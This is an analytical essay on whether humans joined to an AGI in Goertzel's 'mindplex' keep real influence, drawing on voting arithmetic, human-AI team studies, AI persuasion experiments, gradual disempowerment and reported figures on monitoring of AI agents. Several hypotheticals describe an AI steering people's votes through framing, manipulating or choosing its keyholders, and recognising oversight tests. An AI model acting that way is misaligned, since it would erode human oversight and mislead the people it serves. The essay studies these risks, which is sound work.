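In 2007 the New Zealand police invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki before a draft went to parliament. Goertzel and Pitt mention this as a model for collecting people's values to guide an AGI. Some of the people who edited the wiki probably improved the text, but parliament still decided what became law. An AGI that collected values this way would also decide what to do with them.

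The human members of a mindplex have real influence if they can change or stop it when its goals go wrong. Joining people to an AGI makes it safer only if they have this power. Without it, a mindplex might still treat people well because its goals matched theirs, but someone would have had to choose the right goals in advance and make them last. This is the aim of Friendly AI, and Goertzel doubts that anyone can be sure of achieving it.

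### A person with the most votes

Suppose a person and two AIs form a joint mind that settles every yes-or-no question by majority vote. The person holds 40% of the votes and each AI holds 30%. Any two members make a majority, so the person's larger share gives them no more power than either AI. If the AIs agree, their 60% outvotes the person. The person decides the outcome only when the AIs disagree, because whichever AI the person joins then wins with 70%.

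How often the person could decide depends on how alike the AIs are. Suppose that in half of those cases the person simply follows the advice of one of the AIs.

| How the AIs vote | The person can decide | The person's own judgment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 50% of questions | 25% |
| They agree 90% of the time | 10% | 5% |
| They always agree | Never | Never |

A person's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their influence. If decisions need a simple majority and two AIs split the remaining votes equally, the person has the same voting power with 2% of the votes as with 49%, because any two members can outvote the third. With 51%, the person decides everything. Below that, their influence also depends on how often the AIs agree, and AIs built on the same model may agree very often.

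A person with no influence may also fail to notice it. If the AIs always agree with each other, and the person happens to share their opinion on nine questions out of ten, the person gets what they want on those nine. The partnership seems to work well until the AIs disagree with the person on a question the person cares about.

The example leaves out the person's ability to persuade the AIs, which could restore some influence. It also leaves out who chooses and words the questions, which could reduce the person's influence further.

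### When the AI outgrows its human members

Goertzel and Pitt conceded in 2012 that unrestricted AGI will outgrow any system in which people are a significant part. That concession applies to mindplexes too. They noted that people can think only as fast as their neurons fire, and that communicating by keyboard or even conversation is slower still.

The human members of a mindplex could lose their influence in two ways. If they remain a significant part of the mindplex, an AGI outside it will overtake it. If the mindplex keeps pace by letting its AI parts grow, the people become a smaller and smaller part of it. Only a restriction on AGI development would avoid both outcomes.

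The link with people is therefore temporary. While it lasts, people would be most secure if the AI worked better with them than without them. Researchers have measured how often this is true of today's AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = –0.23).

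The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss (–0.54). One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

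Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it do so at the wrong moments.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision. The people judging hotel reviews could therefore change the result, and on average they made it worse. Having the final say can thus conflict with improving the result. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble judging hotel reviews, and anyone who cares mainly about accuracy will have a reason to take the final decision away from people.

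This finding may not hold generally. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. The combinations also seemed to do better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing among fixed options, though the gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant.

A larger analysis has since found similar results for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = –0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so errors by the agents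 may remain.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the job than when both made the whole decision. This suggests a role for people in a mindplex, such as choosing aims while the machines work out how to reach them. But the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the studies that divided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

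Experiments may also underestimate people by giving them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 2024 data and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. Members of a mindplex would work with the same AI for years, so they might learn its weaknesses, but only from questions whose answers eventually became clear. If an AGI recommended a policy whose effects would take fifty years to appear, its human partners would get no useful feedback before they had to decide.

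*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the poor results. It blames them partly on arrangements in which people merely respond to an algorithm, and partly on the gradual loss of human skill. Tong argues that lasting gains come when the AI works as an internal part of a person's thinking, so that the two act as one agent. This is the best argument for tight coupling in the research on teams. But a good score for the pair doesn't show who did the thinking. If the person contributed nothing, the pair would score the same as the AI alone, and the person's lack of contribution would be harder to detect if the two acted as one agent.

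Chess shows how briefly a human partner can remain useful to a machine. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good method of working with the computers had mattered more than the strength of the player. Chess programs have since improved, and it is now doubtful whether a human partner adds anything to the best of them in an ordinary game.

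The comparison with chess is limited, though, because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, while a mindplex would also have to choose its goals. A machine that is better at reaching goals is not necessarily better at choosing them for people, so human members might still have something to contribute after they had stopped being useful in every other way. Whether the rest of the mindplex listened to them would depend on how much power they had.

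### Who supplies the words

Votes and vetoes act on proposals, but a mediating AI can affect people's thinking before there is any proposal. Suppose a clinic's mediating AI notices that many patients have stopped taking their medicine. The staff will probably vote to send reminders if the AI calls them "patients who forget", but to find a cheaper drug if it calls them "patients who cannot afford their prescriptions". The staff vote freely either way, and no record of the vote would show that the AI had affected it. They could object to the description, but only if they knew enough about the patients to see that another was possible.

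Nobody has tested a mediating AI of this kind, but there is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy or a similar issue from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with either an AI or a human persuader. Other participants had a neutral chat for comparison.

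The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by about four points.

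The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that its advantage probably came from the amount of information it gave, whether or not the information was correct. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

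Persuasion also changed people's behavior. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI was instructed to persuade them, so the results do not carry over directly to a group that has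 worked together for years.

Still, a single conversation of about 14 minutes had some effect months later, and a mediating AI would take part in its members' conversations every day. The debaters could see that they had an opponent, but members of a mindplex might regard the mediator's ideas as the group's own, especially as Goertzel wanted the mediator's mind to consist largely of theirs.

The experiment with the slowed-down AI is relevant to how closely people should join with machines. Faster links would let an AI show people more claims, but people would still examine them only as fast as they can think them through. For the human members of a mindplex to argue with the AI on equal terms, the AI might have to write like a person.

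### Competition that rewards removing people

Even a perfectly honest AI could stop needing its human members. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming more powerful.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons why institutions serve people. One is explicit control, as when people vote, go on strike or boycott a company. The other is that institutions depend on human labor and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator cannot antagonize all of them at once. States funded by oil instead of taxes need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. The researchers think institutions' dependence on people may matter more than explicit control, although it is easy to overlook because it has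 always been there.

Applied to a mindplex, the argument concerns what happens when the whole no longer needs its human members to think well. Their votes might survive, but nothing else would give the whole a reason to respect them. The pressure to remove people could come from several directions:

- An organization that insists on close human supervision may lose to a competitor that does not.
- A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of computing, but training a human expert takes years.
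- Laws on wages, safety and taxes make human workers more expensive, and few such laws apply to AI.
- People who expect a machine to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, so fewer of them can do the job when the time comes.

Speed is another reason human members could lose influence, since people cannot follow decisions that thousands of machines make every second. But an AI that thought no faster than people could still replace them for the other reasons. Better brain-computer interfaces would only speed up communication and would not change the cost of copying an expert.

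Software development already shows some of this pressure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once its model Claude was writing most of the code. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

For example, suppose a change to a program takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If an AI writes it in six minutes, the total falls from ten hours to 1.1 hours, about nine times faster. Making the AI write even faster would save at most another six minutes, while removing the reviewer would cut the total to six minutes, a hundred times faster than at the start. As the AI improves, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time.

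Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to figures Anthropic published, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any part the company measured.

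About 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked each action beforehand and blocked one decision in 47,000. A second program reviewed the agents' work afterward and picked out roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic checks, of which about 50 reached a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this second program flagged one or two records in every thousand. By these figures, people in this safety process looked at perhaps one record in every one to two million. Staff also see the agents' work in other ways, such as code review.

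These figures come from the company itself, which used AI to help rate AI's work, and there is no standard method for measuring this. They also don't measure how often a person changed what an agent was going to do. But they describe an arrangement in which people can still set aims and stop the machines while handling a shrinking share of the decisions. An Anthropic study of people using its programming tool fits this description. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

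A division in which people set the goals and machines do most of the work might be stable. The Decoder describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now. They could still choose the goal, but would have to rely on what the machines reported about most of the work, and about whether the goal was worth pursuing.

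Kulveit and colleagues describe how people's role in choosing the direction could become a formality. Politicians might still pass the laws, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. People who wanted to check those systems might need other AI systems to do it. Citizens would formally remain sovereign but could have little real influence, much as a person with 40% of the votes can be the largest voter and still be outvoted.

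Owning the machines may not be enough for the human members to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that capital does not secure power in times of rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Using one institution to protect people from another can also backfire. If a government supports citizens whose jobs have gone to AI, the citizens depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. A mindplex could create the same problem by asking its mediating AI to defend the human members against the other AIs. The more the members needed this protection, the riskier it would be for them to overrule the mediator.

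*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. If progress stalled while machines still needed people for important work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast, but it does little to support the case for mindplexes, which also assumes that AI will advance to superintelligence. Even if progress later stalled, there would be pressure to replace people in any job that a machine could already do more cheaply.

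### Vetoes

If the person in the voting example could veto any decision, the two AIs could no longer act just by agreeing with each other. But the person still could not make the joint mind do anything new.

Whoever makes the proposals can exploit a member who has only a veto. Suppose that patients at a clinic wait ten days for an appointment. The person wants to cut the wait to two days, while the mediating AI, which is trying to save money, prefers nine. The AI proposes nine days, and the person does not veto it because nine is better than ten. The person could have blocked any proposal but gains only one of the eight days they wanted. They would do better with a right to make their own proposals and have the joint mind answer them.

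A veto also takes time to use. A person who spent one minute on each decision, eight hours a day, could examine 480 of them. If the joint mind made a million decisions a day, that would be less than 0.05% of them. Someone or something would have to choose which decisions the person saw, and the protection from the veto would be limited by how well they were chosen.

One solution is to reserve the veto for a few rare decisions, such as changes to the AI's goals, to the shared vocabulary or to the rules about vetoes. People could take weeks over each. This would stop an AI from openly rewriting its purpose, which is probably the most dangerous thing it could do. It would be less effective against a long series of small choices that don't individually look like changes of goals, such as the names the mediator gave to the clinic's patients.

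Competition also creates incentives to weaken or bypass human vetoes. Kulveit and colleagues recommend that laws require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more people gain by getting around it. If only some countries adopt such a rule, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least power.

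### An AI that needs people, or asks them

Goertzel thought it natural for his Singularity Steward to depend on humans for its survival, and the history of states gives this idea some support. But dependence gives people influence only if they can withhold what the other side needs. A dairy farmer depends on cows, but the cows have no say in how the farm works. Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare people who have lost control of the economy to cattle living under systems they neither understand nor influence.

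A superintelligence might not naturally need anything from people, so engineers would have to create the need. For example, the AI's computers might stop every month unless a group of people entered a key, which the group could refuse to do. The AI would then have a reason to keep the keyholders satisfied, but also to influence who became a keyholder or to persuade the keyholders that refusal would be a catastrophe. That might be true if the AI ran hospitals and power stations. A rival without such a lock would avoid the cost and the risk of a shutdown.

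Goertzel and Pitt's proposal to give the AI a built-in motivation to consult people is gentler, since it needs no threat. People could advise the AI but would have no vote, so their influence would depend on how it responded when they disagreed. Suppose it consults them on 1,000 decisions, they object to 50, and it changes its plan in 40 of those cases. That 80% rate could overstate their influence, because they might have objected more often if the AI had explained its plans less persuasively.

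Designers could test whether the AI's recommendations were changing people's minds. For one random sample of plans, people would give their opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation, and for another they would see the recommendation first. If people objected to 200 in 1,000 plans in the first sample and 50 in 1,000 in the second, the recommendations would be changing their minds. Further work would be needed to find out whether the AI was informing or manipulating them. Designers could also limit the AI to messages of human length, or let people hear the opposite case from someone who did not depend on the AI.

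A test like this works only while people can understand the questions. It would also have to continue after the AI became more capable than its testers, and the AI might then recognize the sample. The test is therefore most useful early in an AGI's growth.

### Faster people

Enhancing the human members could keep them from falling behind, and they could remain a significant part of the mindplex as it grew. The 2012 concession might then no longer apply to them. But people whose thinking ran mostly on machines would no longer be the kind of component Goertzel and Pitt had in mind, and their values might have changed as they were enhanced.

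The voting example shows a less obvious problem. Suppose the person gets an implant containing an AI built on the same model as the other two. If they come to rely on it, they will tend to agree with the other AIs, and their 40% of the vote will add little. They will follow the discussion much better and may feel more influential. To protect people's influence, an enhancement would have to help them notice when the AIs were wrong, which probably means building it on a different model with different training.

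Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would represent people's interests faithfully while keeping up with the competition. A delegate would leave the person's own mind unchanged, which avoids the worry about altered values, but the person would still have to check that it was faithful. They could answer a hundred questions without seeing the delegate's answers and count the matches, and ninety-five would be encouraging. But this test would leave out questions the person couldn't answer, which are the ones where they would most need the delegate.

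### The right to leave

People who cannot change a group can sometimes leave it, but Goertzel admitted that people could avoid the mediating AI only by losing touch with everyone else who used it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar problem across culture as a whole, with people who refuse to use AI increasingly disadvantaged once it handles much of the news, entertainment and social life. People might need AI to access some parts of culture, just as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

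Human members can gain influence by threatening to leave only if the mindplex would lose something when they left. Suppose people do 40% of its useful thinking. If half of them threaten to leave, the mindplex stands to lose a fifth of its output and will probably negotiate. If people do 1% of the thinking, the same threat puts just half a percent of its output at risk. The threat weakens as the AI grows, so it would fail when people needed it most.

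Designers could make leaving easier by creating several mindplexes that compete for members and letting people take their records and vocabulary from one to another. A mindplex that ignored its members might then lose them to a competitor. This works as long as mindplexes want human members. If they came to compete for electricity and computers instead, the most successful might have no human members.

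A stronger version would let members who left take a share of the mindplex's computers, energy and money. Their departure would then hurt the mindplex even if it no longer needed their ideas. Partners who leave a firm can sometimes claim a share of its assets because a court will make the firm pay. Members of a mindplex would also need a court, one outside the mindplex and strong enough to overrule it.
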